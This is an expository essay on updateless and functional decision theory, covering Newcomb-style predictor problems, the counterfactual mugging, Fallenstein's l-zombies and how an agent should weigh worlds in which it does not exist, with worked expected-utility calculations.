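# Updateless decision theory and agents who exist only in some possible worlds

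## What is updateless decision theory?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of what it is rational for an agent to do, given its beliefs and desires. On most such theories, the agent first updates its beliefs on what it has observed and then picks the best available action. An agent that follows UDT skips the first step. It finds the plan that would have looked best before it observed anything, then does what that plan prescribes for its current situation. The two procedures usually lead to the same action. They can lead to different actions when somebody has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction, and philosophers still disagree about what a rational agent would do in those cases.

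Decision theorists rank options by expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability if the agent takes that option. A lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of $50 has an expected utility of $5 if utility is measured in dollars, as it is in all the examples below. A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every situation the agent might face, such as "bet after seeing a heart, pass after seeing anything else". A possible world is one complete way things might be, leaving out only the agent's own policy. The probabilities used to calculate expected utility start from the agent's prior, which is the probability it gives to each possible world before it takes any observation into account. For a shuffled pack lying face down, the prior for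 each card being on top is 1/52. Updating on an observation means eliminating the worlds it rules out and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. If the agent glimpses only that the top card is a heart, each of the thirteen hearts gets a probability of 1/13 and every other card gets zero.

Updating is often harmless. The expected utility of a policy is a sum over possible worlds, which can be divided into those where the agent sees a heart and those where it sees something else. If the agent's response to a heart makes a difference only in worlds where it sees one, it can choose the best response for each group separately. Updating on a heart multiplies every probability in the first group by four, which doesn't change how the possible responses rank.

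In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the 2009 post on the discussion forum LessWrong from which UDT developed, Wei Dai gives the example of an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and it receives a logarithmic score. Dai's agent never updates. It looks for the rule for making predictions from past draws that has the best average score over every order in which the balls might come out. That rule is to divide the number of red balls left by the total number of balls left, which gives 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. A Bayesian who updated after each draw would give the same answers.

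However, the argument depends on a condition that a predictor can make false. A predictor, which many of the sources call Omega, is a being or process that acts on a forecast of the agent's choice. When a predictor is present, what the agent would do on seeing a heart can matter in worlds where it sees a spade.

### Two full boxes

In 1969 Robert Nozick published a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. Box A holds $1,000, Box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the agent may take both boxes or only B. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version they credit to Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. The agent sees that both are full before choosing. The predictor, who is right 99 times in 100, has put the million in B if and only if she forecast that the agent would take only B on seeing both boxes full.

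Taking both boxes now yields $1,001,000, and taking only B yields $1,000,000. Under both established theories of choice, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent takes both. An agent following CDT picks the action with the best effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the probabilities in the causal theorist's expected-utility sum depend causally, not just evidentially, on the option. Nothing the agent does can empty box B, so it takes both. An agent following EDT picks the action that it would be the best news to learn of. When box B is opaque, this agent leaves the $1,000, because leaving it is evidence that B is full. When the agent can already see what is in B, its choice gives it no new evidence about the contents, so it takes both boxes too.

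An agent that follows UDT compares policies from the prior. On finding B empty, either kind of agent takes the $1,000 in A, so the policies differ only in the response to two full boxes:

- Leave A: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.
- Take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

So the agent leaves the $1,000, even though it can see the money. The large gap arises because the policy affects what the agent sees. Agents disposed to take both boxes find B empty 99 times in 100, and the calculation that favours taking both applies only in the rare case where the predictor is wrong.

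Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, accepts that agents who leave A end up richer, but holds that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than leaving A. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent warned in advance would commit to leaving A, and that an EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the boxes, which is an odd thing for a rational agent to want. Their main argument is that agents who leave A make more money. Both sides calculate the payoffs correctly, but Schwarz judges the act by what it gains given everything the agent now knows, while Yudkowsky and Soares judge it by how agents who act that way tend to fare.

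Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that many people change their answer when the story changes. In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and will give them a lift only if she predicts that they will pay her $1,000 once they are safe in town. If being rescued is worth a million dollars to the passenger, this is the transparent Newcomb problem with the lift in place of the full box. Yet people who would take both boxes often think they should pay the driver. That is some evidence against trusting the intuition about boxes. It is weaker evidence for leaving the $1,000 than it seems, because, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, the wish to pay the driver may come from gratitude.

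### The counterfactual mugging

The agent in Drescher's problem at least gets the million. Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging* (March 2009) describes an agent who is asked to pay and will get nothing in return. Omega, whom the agent knows to be honest and an excellent predictor, appears and says it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay on tails. Nesov stipulated that the agent will never meet Omega again, that paying changes nothing else, and that the coin is deterministic, so there is no sizeable share of parallel universes in which the coin landed heads and a copy of the agent gets the $10,000.

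Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. An agent that follows UDT uses the first comparison and pays.

CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*. Both have updated on the coin landing tails. For a CDT agent, the only effect of paying is losing $100. An EDT agent can accept that paying is evidence that Omega would have rewarded it on heads, but it now gives heads probability zero, so that reward adds nothing to its expected utility.

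Paying is the better policy even if Omega's predictions are only slightly more accurate than a coin flip, because the possible reward is much larger than the payment. If Omega predicts correctly with probability p, paying has an expected value of $5,000p − $50 and refusing has one of $5,000(1 − p), so paying is better when p exceeds 0.505.

Both kinds of refuser would have welcomed a way to bind themselves beforehand. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party that costs the agent $1,000 if it ever turns Omega down. In his story the agent cannot sign one in time, because it first hears of the game after the coin has landed. Philosophers had argued over the same problem before UDT had a name. In 2004, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defended standard decision theory against cases in which it leads agents to disaster. They argued that a rule is not at fault if the disaster strikes only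 agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argued that this defence has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and that philosophers should reject it. If he is right, the refuser cannot excuse the expected loss of $4,950 by saying that nobody offered a contract.

One reader of Nesov's post answered with a rival being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega. Paying is then worth $4,950(1 − p) in expectation and refusing is worth $10,000p, so the agent should refuse if p is above about 0.33. An updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega on the grounds that Omega is the one who turned up, because that is an observation like any other. It can reply that its prior put p far below 0.33. The objection doesn't refute Nesov's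 own case, since he stipulates what the agent faces, but it shows how much the theory depends on the prior. If the prior is wrong, an updateless agent has no later step at which evidence would correct it in the ordinary way.

### From UDT to FDT

Dai published his post later in 2009, and the counterfactual mugging was its first example. He wrote it as a short computer program, with heads and tails swapped from Nesov's version. The agent is a piece of code, S, that takes everything it has observed as input and returns an output. The program calls S in the branch where Omega asks for the money, and in the other branch it uses a prediction of what S would return on the same input. One output therefore determines what happens in both branches, and the agent picks the output with the best consequences across the whole program, weighted by the prior. Dai noted that the agent may ignore any world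 that neither gives S that input nor depends on its output in some other way, but that it never has to set such a world's probability to zero and rescale the others.

This first version chose an output for the one input that the agent had received. Dai moved to whole policies in a follow-up of February 2010, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the revised rule as a formula. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

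EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over the ways E in which events might unfold, M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to E if it implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. All of this happens before any input arrives. When the input X does arrive, the agent looks up what the best mapping assigns to X and does it.

The revision matters when, for example, two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms, one seeing the number 1 and the other the number 2, and both win a prize if they press different buttons. An agent that picks an output for "1" alone has to guess what it would output for "2", whereas picking a mapping from numbers to buttons settles both outputs at once.

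In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) find two separate ideas in UDT. The first is policy selection, which they also trace to David Gauthier's 1994 work and compare with a procedure of Meacham's. An agent that selects policies can act as though it had updated whenever that is the best policy, but an agent that updates can't always act as though it had selected a policy. The second idea is that the agent should reason as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm wherever anyone runs or models that algorithm. Policy selection isn't enough on its own, because an agent that judged policies only by their causal effects would treat a forecast made from an old copy of its source code as unaffected by its choice.

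Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, develops the idea about algorithms. It grew out of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which his *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) summed up as choosing as though one controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. An FDT agent has a model of the world with a variable for its decision function's output on its present input. It sets that variable to each available action in turn, works out what else would change, including the predictor's forecast, and takes the action with the best result. When it sees two full boxes, it switches to the variable for the input "both full" but keeps its probabilities unchanged, so it still considers the worlds where B is empty.

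FDT agents are therefore updateless in practice, and they leave the $1,000 in Drescher's problem. By the same rule, they pay Nesov's mugger, provided that the model uses the probabilities from before the toss. Unlike the 2010 version of UDT, the published equation for FDT ranges over actions for a single input instead of whole policies. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a policy version and that, as far as they can tell, the choice matters only in problems with several agents. The theories also differ in how they determine what depends on the agent's output. Dai left this to an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine". Yudkowsky and Soares represent the dependence as a graph, modeled on causal graphs, and concede that nobody yet knows how to construct such a graph from evidence. UDT and FDT lead to the same choices for a lone agent facing a predictor whose workings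 the problem specifies.

The agents in all these stories exist whichever way things go. The one who pays on tails would also have existed on heads, to collect the $10,000. The one who finds box B empty still gets $1,000, and the hitchhiker exists even if she is left in the desert. But a predictor could also forecast the choice of someone who does not exist yet, and create her only if the forecast comes out a certain way. Or a coin could land so that she never exists, while someone in that world still acts on what she would have chosen. Her own existence is then something she has observed, and an agent that does not update has no obvious justification for ignoring absent worlds, the possible worlds in which she does not exist. If her choice affects what happens in an absent world, or whether she exists at all, should she count what happens in absent worlds?

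## Can an agent take its own existence as evidence?

One argument for ignoring worlds in which an agent doesn't exist starts from Descartes's point that nobody can think "I think, therefore I am" and be wrong. An agent can therefore be certain that it exists, and rule out every world in which it doesn't. In February 2014 Benja Fallenstein, Soares's co-author on *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argued on LessWrong that this is a sound way to form beliefs but a bad way to make certain choices. Fallenstein's argument concerns people who could have existed but never do, and whose choices can still matter.

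### Minds that nobody runs

Fallenstein assumes that human thinking is a computation. For any possible person there is then a Turing machine (an idealised computer that follows a fixed table of rules) that would go through all that person's thoughts if somebody ran it. Fallenstein also assumes that a computation has conscious experiences only if something physical carries it out. An l-zombie, short for "logical zombie", is a possible person's program that is never run. The zombies that philosophers usually discuss have working human brains but no experiences, while an l-zombie has neither. It is only a piece of mathematics, but if anybody ran it, it would produce the words "I think, therefore I am", just as a living person does.

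Fallenstein doubts that there are any l-zombies. The evidence suggests that space is infinite, and if so, every physically possible brain probably exists somewhere. But nobody can be sure of that, so Fallenstein asks what a person should think in a smaller universe, where most possible minds never run.

If an agent declines to treat her experiences as evidence that she physically exists, she must conclude that she is almost certainly an l-zombie, because possible minds vastly outnumber the ones that a small universe has room for. There are about 10^301 different programs just 1,000 bits long, and a program for a human mind would be far longer, while the observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms. She can't avoid this conclusion by arguing that her universe seems to follow simple laws and that simple hypotheses deserve a high prior. An l-zombie's program could start with memories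 of having read about simple laws. The real universe could also have simple laws while she is an l-zombie in some messy simulation that nobody runs. Even if she knew the true laws, her only evidence that they produce someone like her is that she exists, and she has refused to use that evidence.

Fallenstein can't accept this conclusion, and avoids it by comparing the results of different rules for forming beliefs across every mind that might follow them. If the rule is to conclude that one exists, everyone who physically exists is right. The l-zombies are wrong, but nobody ever experiences their mistaken thoughts, so every conscious thought on the subject is true. If the rule is not to draw that conclusion, living people believe that they almost certainly don't physically exist, and nobody benefits. So a person should conclude that she exists.

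Fallenstein defends updating on one's own existence by treating "I exist" as a policy that does well across both the minds that run and those that don't, called l-zombies. This is an odd way to defend updating, because it is the kind of argument an updateless agent would give. The defence works only as long as l-zombies do no damage by wrongly concluding that they exist.

### The biased coin

A predictor can make updating on evidence harmful. In Fallenstein's example, Omega has just tossed a coin that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads, and it landed heads. Omega now lets the agent choose whether Omega will (A) create a friendly AI, which would secure humanity's future, or (B) destroy humanity. Before the toss, Omega predicted what the agent would choose on heads. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have created the friendly AI if it had predicted B, and destroyed humanity if it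 had predicted A or been unable to make a confident prediction.

If humanity's survival counts as 1 and its destruction as 0, the two policies score as follows:

- Choose A: 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001.
- Choose B: 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999.

Making oneself hard to predict doesn't help, because Omega then destroys humanity on tails and the score is at most 0.001. An agent that updates on hearing "heads" assigns heads a probability of 1. It calculates a score of 1 for A and 0 for B, so it chooses A.

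If the coin lands tails, nobody hears Omega announce that it landed heads. The mind that would hear this never runs, so it is an l-zombie, but Omega still acts on what it would choose. Suppose its program infers from hearing "heads" that the coin must have landed heads, and therefore that it should choose A. A mistake like this harmed nobody in the earlier case, but here it kills everyone in 999 cases out of 1,000. The program receives the same input whichever way the coin lands, so it cannot use that input to determine how the coin landed.

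The person in this story may well be alive on tails and never get the offer. Fallenstein also considers a version in which Omega tossed the coin a million years ago and would have turned Alpha Centauri purple on tails, so that nobody with the agent's exact memories would ever have lived in that world. In 2010 Fallenstein rejected B in such cases, because the agent could never have had a motive to bind itself to B. The l-zombie argument was part of the reason Fallenstein later accepted B.

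A defender of updating could answer that the living person's experiences are evidence the l-zombie lacks. Ideally she would choose A if she were conscious, and her program would choose B if it never ran. But on Fallenstein's assumptions no program can follow that policy, because being conscious makes no difference to what a program outputs, so the l-zombie chooses whatever the living person chooses. Fallenstein is uneasy about this picture, in which mathematics explains everything people say about their own consciousness but being conscious requires something more. Someone who thinks that experiences affect what people say and do will reject the assumptions, and can hold that the living person has evidence the l-zombie lacks, but would still have to explain why Omega's predictions are correct.

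### Does an unrun program say anything?

Several readers thought the argument went wrong earlier, when Fallenstein described l-zombies as concluding things. A calculator that nobody switches on never displays the answer to 6 + 9. Likewise, an l-zombie never says "I think, therefore I am", because somebody would have to run it for it to say anything, and then it would no longer be an l-zombie.

Scott Garrabrant, another participant in the discussion, replied that pi has a googolth digit (the digit in position 10^100) even though nobody has calculated it. Likewise, a decision procedure has an output even if nobody has run it and nobody knows what the output is. Another reader added that statisticians often ask this sort of question, for example when they estimate what a field would have yielded with a fertiliser the farmer didn't use.

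The objectors answered that the digits of pi don't depend on whether anyone works them out, but whether a program is conscious does depend on whether anything runs it. One of them accused Garrabrant of mixing up two situations. When the program speaks, it is running, so what it says is true, and when it isn't conscious, it says nothing, so it never says anything false. Garrabrant agreed that an l-zombie has to run before it can do anything in the world, and said he was defending only the claim that its output is a fact. He also held the more radical view that there is no real difference between minds that run and minds that don't, so the idea of an l-zombie makes no sense.

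The objectors are right that no l-zombie has a false belief. This makes "I think, therefore I am" more secure than Fallenstein made it, since it no longer depends on l-zombies' mistakes being harmless. But it doesn't justify choice A, because the calculation that favours B needs only the predictor in the story and a fact for the predictor to act on, namely what the agent would choose on hearing "heads", which Garrabrant's reply supplies.

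### Prediction with and without simulation

Other readers asked how Omega could know what the agent would choose. If Omega can find out only by working through the agent's thoughts one by one, then it runs the agent's mind, and the mind that hears "heads" in the tails world isn't an l-zombie.

It is sometimes possible to predict what a program will do without running it. Someone who has seen a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200 can predict that it will turn 10,000 into 20,000, even without having the code. Someone with the code can sometimes prove that the program will never stop, which nobody could discover by running it. Fallenstein was fairly confident that Yudkowsky would pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging, just from reading Yudkowsky's comments on the site.

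On the other side, a reader argued that a sufficiently detailed prediction of a mind does run that mind. The reader imagined a man who denies having an interpreter, the software that runs programs written in a given language, and says he only has a tool that analyses a program and works out what the result would have been. If the tool works out every step, it is an interpreter whatever he calls it. Fallenstein had no rule for when a physical process counts as running a particular mind, and conceded that this was a weak point.

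But Omega doesn't need that much detail. Suppose a cruder Omega always guesses, and is right with probability p. Choosing B then scores 0.999p, and choosing A scores 0.001 + 0.999(1 − p), so B is better if p is above about 0.5005. Someone who had read a few of the agent's letters might predict its choice that accurately.

Suppose that Omega does simulate the agent in full before the toss, and tells the simulated agent that the coin landed heads. An agent that hears "heads" may then be the simulation. If it is the real person, choosing A saves humanity. If it is the simulation, Omega hasn't tossed the coin yet, and choosing B saves humanity in the 999 cases out of 1,000 where the coin lands tails. Let q be the probability that the agent is the simulation. Choosing B is worth 0.999q and choosing A is worth 1 − q, so B is better once q is slightly more than one half. q should be about 0.999,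 because Omega runs the simulation every time, whereas a real person hears "heads" only once in 1,000 times. Rival rules for self-locating belief give slightly different values of q, but the differences are too small to change the choice.

So if Omega simulates the agent, an ordinary agent that updates on its experiences and considers only the effects of its own act will also choose B. It can conclude that it exists, but not that the coin landed heads. This requires a simulated agent to care about people outside the simulation, which is plausible when humanity is at stake but less so when the prize is $10,000 that someone else will spend.

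Updating and updateless agents disagree only when the prediction is too crude to contain a conscious copy of the agent. The anonymous LessWrong post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026) therefore sets detailed simulation aside, noting that functional decision theory (FDT) is supposed to change what an agent does even if the predictor is right only 60% of the time. Some defenders of FDT reply that the part of a mind that makes the decision may be quite simple. Even a crude model could then contain that part, and the agent could wonder whether it is inside the predictor's head. The post rejects this because an agent having a rich experience knows that the experience is happening, and a crude model has no such experience. To get exactly the updateless answer, the agent would have to be completely neutral about whether its experience was happening, and so give up the kind of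 certainty Descartes had that he was thinking.

A commenter answered that the person may be able to distinguish the two situations, but her simple decision procedure doesn't, and it gives the same output in both. That is probably the best reply available, but it replaces the argument about simulation with Fallenstein's claim that the procedure makes the choice and has less information than the person does.

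### Choosing B and being sad about it

Fallenstein says the agent should choose B and be deeply sad about it, even though, by the prior, her policy had a 99.9% chance of saving humanity. The only conscious being who ever announces the choice of B is one for whom the coin landed heads, and she is about to see humanity destroyed. If the coin had landed tails, any cheerful thoughts would belong to an l-zombie, and nobody would feel them. So anyone who actually felt cheerful would be wrong about her situation.

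In Fallenstein's conclusion, a person acts on different probabilities from the ones she believes. She acts as if heads had a probability of 0.001, but believes that the coin landed heads. Fallenstein grants that the beliefs play no fundamental role in choosing, and expects a well-designed AI to rely on updateless reasoning. But people also want to know what the world is like, even when knowing wouldn't change what they do, and "I think, therefore I am" helps them find out.

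The same distinction settles most of a dispute about the Great Filter. In Robin Hanson's *The Great Filter*, the filter is whatever stops dead matter from developing into civilisations that spread through space. Nobody has seen such a civilisation, so at least one step must be very hard. Hanson argues that signs of life elsewhere would probably be bad news, because if it was easy for life to get as far as humans have, the hard step is more likely to lie ahead of us.

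Dai (2010), in *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, argued the opposite. He imagined that Omega hid a doomsday device in the solar system a million years ago, predicted whether the agent would one day press a certain button, and tossed a fair coin. On tails Omega did nothing. On heads, it set the device to destroy the Earth just after the agent presses the button if it had predicted that the agent would press, and to destroy the Earth at once, a million years ago, if it had predicted that the agent wouldn't. Let H be the value of human history so far, and F the value of the future that humanity will have if nothing destroys it. From the prior:

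- Press: ½(H + F) + ½H = H + ½F.
- Don't press: ½(H + F) + ½ × 0 = ½H + ½F.

Pressing is better by ½H if human history has been worth having, as Dai assumes. But refusing looks safe to someone standing at the button. She is alive, so the device didn't go off a million years ago, and it will go off now only if she presses. Refusing does harm only in an absent world, where humanity never came into being.

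Fallenstein reduces the case to a choice between having Omega destroy the world now and having Omega destroy it a million years ago. In the second case the chooser never lives, but her choice as an l-zombie still counts. Like Dai, Fallenstein would have the world destroyed now, since that at least gives humanity the time it has had. Dai also concluded that learning that the filter lies ahead must be good news, because anyone who could place the filter would place it late. Fallenstein disagrees, because only people who still have to get through the filter can learn that it lies ahead.

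Hanson made a similar reply under Dai's post. He wrote that a late filter may be better from a God's-eye view, but that people who already know they have got this far should find it discouraging. Dai admitted that he didn't really know why anyone calls news good or bad, and that he might well be wrong.

Fallenstein and Hanson are right about this, and their point is compatible with Dai's choice. In the simplest case, where a filter destroys everyone it reaches, choosing a late filter over an early one means getting H instead of nothing. For someone who already has H, learning that the filter is late means losing F. These are different comparisons, so a late filter can be the better choice and still be terrible news. Dai and Hanson also agree about what to do, since Dai accepts that UDT can justify spending heavily on preventing a late filter, because the people who face that decision are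 more common in universes where the filter is late.

### If every possible world is real

Fallenstein's argument assumes a universe with room for only a few of the possible minds, but Dai had a much larger one in mind. Three years before UDT, Dai (2006) suggested in *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure* that a decision-maker should identify the mathematical structure that corresponds to itself, find all the larger structures that contain it, decide which of them it cares about, and work out what each option would lead to in those. In his first post on UDT, he took as his default the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically. He also allowed for agents that have preferences about mathematical structures whether or not any of them are physically real.

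If every possible world is real, there are no l-zombies, because every possible mind runs somewhere. The agent learns which world it is in from seeing the coin land heads, but not that the tails worlds are unreal. Dai, commenting on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, said that this view fits UDT very well, since an agent has little reason to give zero weight to worlds that exist. Choosing B then sacrifices humanity in one place to save it in others. There is also much less reason to follow the advice to be sad, since the people in the tails worlds are alive and safe. Nesov ruled out this comfort in the counterfactual mugging by stipulating that almost no parallel universes contain the winning toss.

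If heads and tails both happen, however, it isn't obvious what the 0.001 measures. Garrabrant answered that it measures how much the agent cares about each world. He cared more about simple worlds, meaning those that a short program can generate, and he thought no fact could make this way of caring correct or incorrect. A week after the l-zombie argument, Fallenstein, writing as Benya (2014), resisted this view in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*. A world with one freak event, such as a voice from the sky telling everyone on Earth that all mathematical structures exist, would take a much longer program to generate, but Fallenstein didn't care about it correspondingly less.

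In the discussion of *I like simplicity*, another commenter raised a more serious objection. A man who believes that a teapot orbits the Sun between Mars and Jupiter could say he cares most about the copies of himself in solar systems with such a teapot. His belief would then be as safe from evidence as Garrabrant's. Two physicists who expected different results from an experiment would have a moral disagreement that the experiment wouldn't settle. Garrabrant accepted there was no objective difference between the man with the teapot and himself. Dai warned against treating a preference for simple worlds as a standard everyone should follow, and thought the question would have to wait for progress on what it means to have the right values.

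If probabilities measure how much an agent cares about each world, then in the Omega's coin problem, an agent that cares only about worlds like the one it observes will choose A, and this is not a mistake by UDT's standards. UDT requires the agent to follow the best policy given its weights, but doesn't require it to care about the tails worlds. So treating every world as real makes it easier to understand why an agent might not update, but leaves fewer grounds within UDT for criticizing an agent that acts as if it had updated.

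*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* asks defenders of FDT to state openly which assumptions of this kind they are making. In its blackmail example, Omega threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless the agent pays $100. Making the threat costs Omega a little, and Omega makes it only if it predicts that the agent will pay. An FDT agent refuses. The usual defence is that agents who refuse do better because they rarely receive threats. The post accepts this as a reason to become such an agent in advance, but considers it a weak reason to refuse for someone who has already received the threat and never had the chance to prepare.

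The author finds three ways to make sense of refusing at that point. Other branches of reality may exist, and refusing may prevent the threat in those. Refusing may make the present situation impossible, so that the threat never happened. Or the agent may be the abstract computation that the predictor is reasoning about, and not just the person holding the letter. Fallenstein uses the third, treating the agent as a mathematical process present in both the heads world and the tails world. The argument doesn't require other branches to exist.

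Several commenters denied that such claims are necessary. One compared the refusal to a single game of poker in which a good strategy is to roll a die and fold on certain numbers. The player folds even when raising would win more on average in that hand, and nobody takes this to mean that she believes in alternate realities. The author replied that poker players usually play many hands, so the strategy wins them more over time. Others pointed out that every decision theory involves imagining acts that the agent won't perform. The author answered that standard theories consider only acts that the agent could perform if it chose to, whereas an FDT agent also has to consider that its own present situation might be impossible.

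The post makes a strong case for clarity, but its author dismisses one alternative too quickly. An agent could care about what happens in unrealised worlds without believing that they are real. The author calls this a formal trick, arguing that people don't care about things they don't, at some level, believe in. But Dai's first post explicitly allowed such preferences, and a person can be sincerely glad to have had a policy that would have saved people if a coin had landed differently. Dai also pointed out that the appeal to real worlds fails if Omega decides by the parity of some digit of pi instead of a coin. No possible world has a different digit, so an agent that pays Omega can't be helping anyone in such a world.

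People who want to avoid these questions altogether can instead turn to *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, which proposes treating such views as advice about what to commit to rather than as rivals to CDT and EDT. But an agent needs a time at which it can make the commitment, and an agent whose existence depends on a coin that Omega tossed before it was born never had such a time.

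## What goes wrong when an agent updates on an existence it can influence?

The l-zombie argument was only part of what changed Fallenstein's mind about updating. At the end of February 2014, Fallenstein published another case, in which the most straightforward way of updating gives an answer that Fallenstein considered crazy, whereas updating in the biased coin case at least gives an answer that looks sensible. The toss alone determines whether anyone hears "heads" in the biased coin case, but in the new case, whether anyone faces the choice depends partly on what that person would choose.

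### The button

Omega puts the agent into suspended animation in 2014 and wakes her in 2100. It hands her a box with a red button and explains that pressing the button will leave her worse off than leaving it alone. Omega has given her the button because either humanity flourished and Omega predicted that she would press it, or humanity died out and Omega predicted that she wouldn't. In any other case, Omega would have woken her in 2100 without a button. She can't tell what happened to humanity, and if it died out, she can't bring it back.

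In the original story, pressing meant that Omega would torture the agent and her friends to death. A reader complained that this was needlessly upsetting, and Fallenstein apologised and agreed that a loss of $1 would have made the point just as well. So let the cost of pressing be 1, on a scale where humanity's flourishing is worth 1,000 and its extinction 0. Before she learns anything, the agent considers the two fates equally likely, and she knows that Omega's predictions are wrong 1 time in 100. There are then four possible worlds:

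| Possible world | Prior | If she would press | If she would not press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity flourishes, Omega predicts correctly | 0.495 | Button, 999 | No button, 1,000 |
| Humanity flourishes, Omega is wrong | 0.005 | No button, 1,000 | Button, 1,000 |
| Humanity dies out, Omega predicts correctly | 0.495 | No button, 0 | Button, 0 |
| Humanity dies out, Omega is wrong | 0.005 | Button, −1 | No button, 0 |

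Fallenstein thinks she clearly shouldn't press. Her choice affects only whether she pays the cost and in which worlds she gets the button, not humanity's fate.

An updateless agent reaches this answer by adding up the columns. Fallenstein does so with simple updateless decision theory (SUDT), a small formal model of UDT from *SUDT* (2014):

- Press: 0.495 × 999 + 0.005 × 1,000 + 0.495 × 0 + 0.005 × (−1) = 499.5.
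- Don't press: 0.495 × 1,000 + 0.005 × 1,000 + 0.495 × 0 + 0.005 × 0 = 500.

The difference is half the cost of pressing, because she gets a button with probability one half under either policy.

The woman in this story is alive in all four worlds, but she has the experience of holding the button and deciding what to do with it in only some of them. Fallenstein counts an agent as existing in a world only if the version of her that makes the decision is conscious there, so by this standard she does not exist in a world where she wakes up and finds no button. Omega could instead build a person from scratch to hold the button, and otherwise build nobody. The numbers would stay the same, provided she regarded her own life as neither a gain nor a loss.

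### Two ways to leave out absent worlds

Suppose the agent wants to update on the fact that she is holding a button. Ordinarily she would eliminate the worlds where she has no button and rescale the probabilities of the rest. But which worlds those are depends on her policy, so she needs a rule for which worlds to eliminate.

Let P(w) be the prior probability of world w, and let U(π, w) be the utility of what happens in w if her policy is π. Let m(π, w) be 1 if she exists in w under that policy, and 0 if she doesn't. (Fallenstein also allows other values, for views on which some experiences exist to a greater degree than others.) In this notation, SUDT gives a policy the score

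SUDT(π) = Σ P(w) × U(π, w),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds.

The first updating rule that Fallenstein considers is naive Bayesian decision theory (NBDT). For each policy, the agent keeps only the worlds where she would exist under that policy, rescales their probabilities, and works out the expected utility:

NBDT(π) = (Σ P(w) × m(π, w) × U(π, w)) ÷ (Σ P(w) × m(π, w)).

If she would press, she holds the button only in the first and fourth worlds in the table. Their probabilities add up to 0.5. If she wouldn't press, she holds it only in the second and third, which also add up to 0.5. So the scores are:

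- Press: (0.495 × 999 − 0.005 × 1) ÷ 0.5 = 989.
- Don't press: (0.005 × 1,000 + 0.495 × 0) ÷ 0.5 = 10.

An agent that follows NBDT presses, and thinks she has an overwhelming reason to.

The fault might lie in the rescaling, so Fallenstein also tries pseudo-Bayesian decision theory (PBDT). An agent that follows PBDT keeps the prior probabilities, but treats every absent world as having a utility of zero:

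PBDT(π) = Σ P(w) × m(π, w) × U(π, w).

This turns updating into a kind of indifference, in which the agent still considers worlds without her possible but doesn't care what happens in them. A reader of *SUDT* had proposed something similar, with separate outcomes for a good future with her, a bad future with her, a good future without her, and a bad future without her. If she gives the last two the same utility, she will choose A in the biased-coin case, just as if she had updated.

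Fallenstein showed that PBDT and NBDT always lead to the same choice when the agent can't influence whether she exists. The two formulas differ only in that NBDT divides by the probability that she exists. If that probability is the same under every policy, dividing by it doesn't change which policy scores highest. In the biased-coin case, for example, A scores 0.001 and B scores 0 under PBDT, and they score 1 and 0 under NBDT.

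In the button case, the agent influences where she exists, but her total probability of existing is 0.5 whatever she would do. So PBDT gives 494.5 for pressing and 5 for not pressing, half the NBDT scores, and the agent still presses.

### Who gets a button

To see the agent's mistake, suppose the story runs 1,000 times with an agent who would press the button and 1,000 times with one who wouldn't. Humanity flourishes in 500 runs of each group. The agent has a button in 500 runs of each group too, but humanity flourishes in 495 of those runs if she is a presser and in only 5 if she isn't. Someone who surveyed only the people with buttons would conclude that humanity flourishes 99% of the time with pressers and 1% of the time with non-pressers, even though a survey of everybody would show no connection between being a presser and humanity flourishing.

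Surveys that leave people out often produce connections like this. Suppose a restaurant closes unless it has good food or a good location. Among the restaurants that survive, bad food is a sign of a good location, but an owner can't get a better location by cooking worse. An agent who follows NBDT makes a mistake like that of an owner who tries. She notices that people who have a button and press it nearly always live in flourishing worlds, so she presses hers in the hope of living in one.

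The agent would make the same mistake even if she had much more to lose by pressing. If pressing lowers her utility by c, its NBDT score is 990 − c, so she presses whenever c is less than 980. She would give up almost as much as humanity's survival is worth to her, without making humanity any safer. The mistake also doesn't require a very good predictor. If Omega is right only 51% of the time and c is 1, pressing scores 509 and not pressing scores 490.

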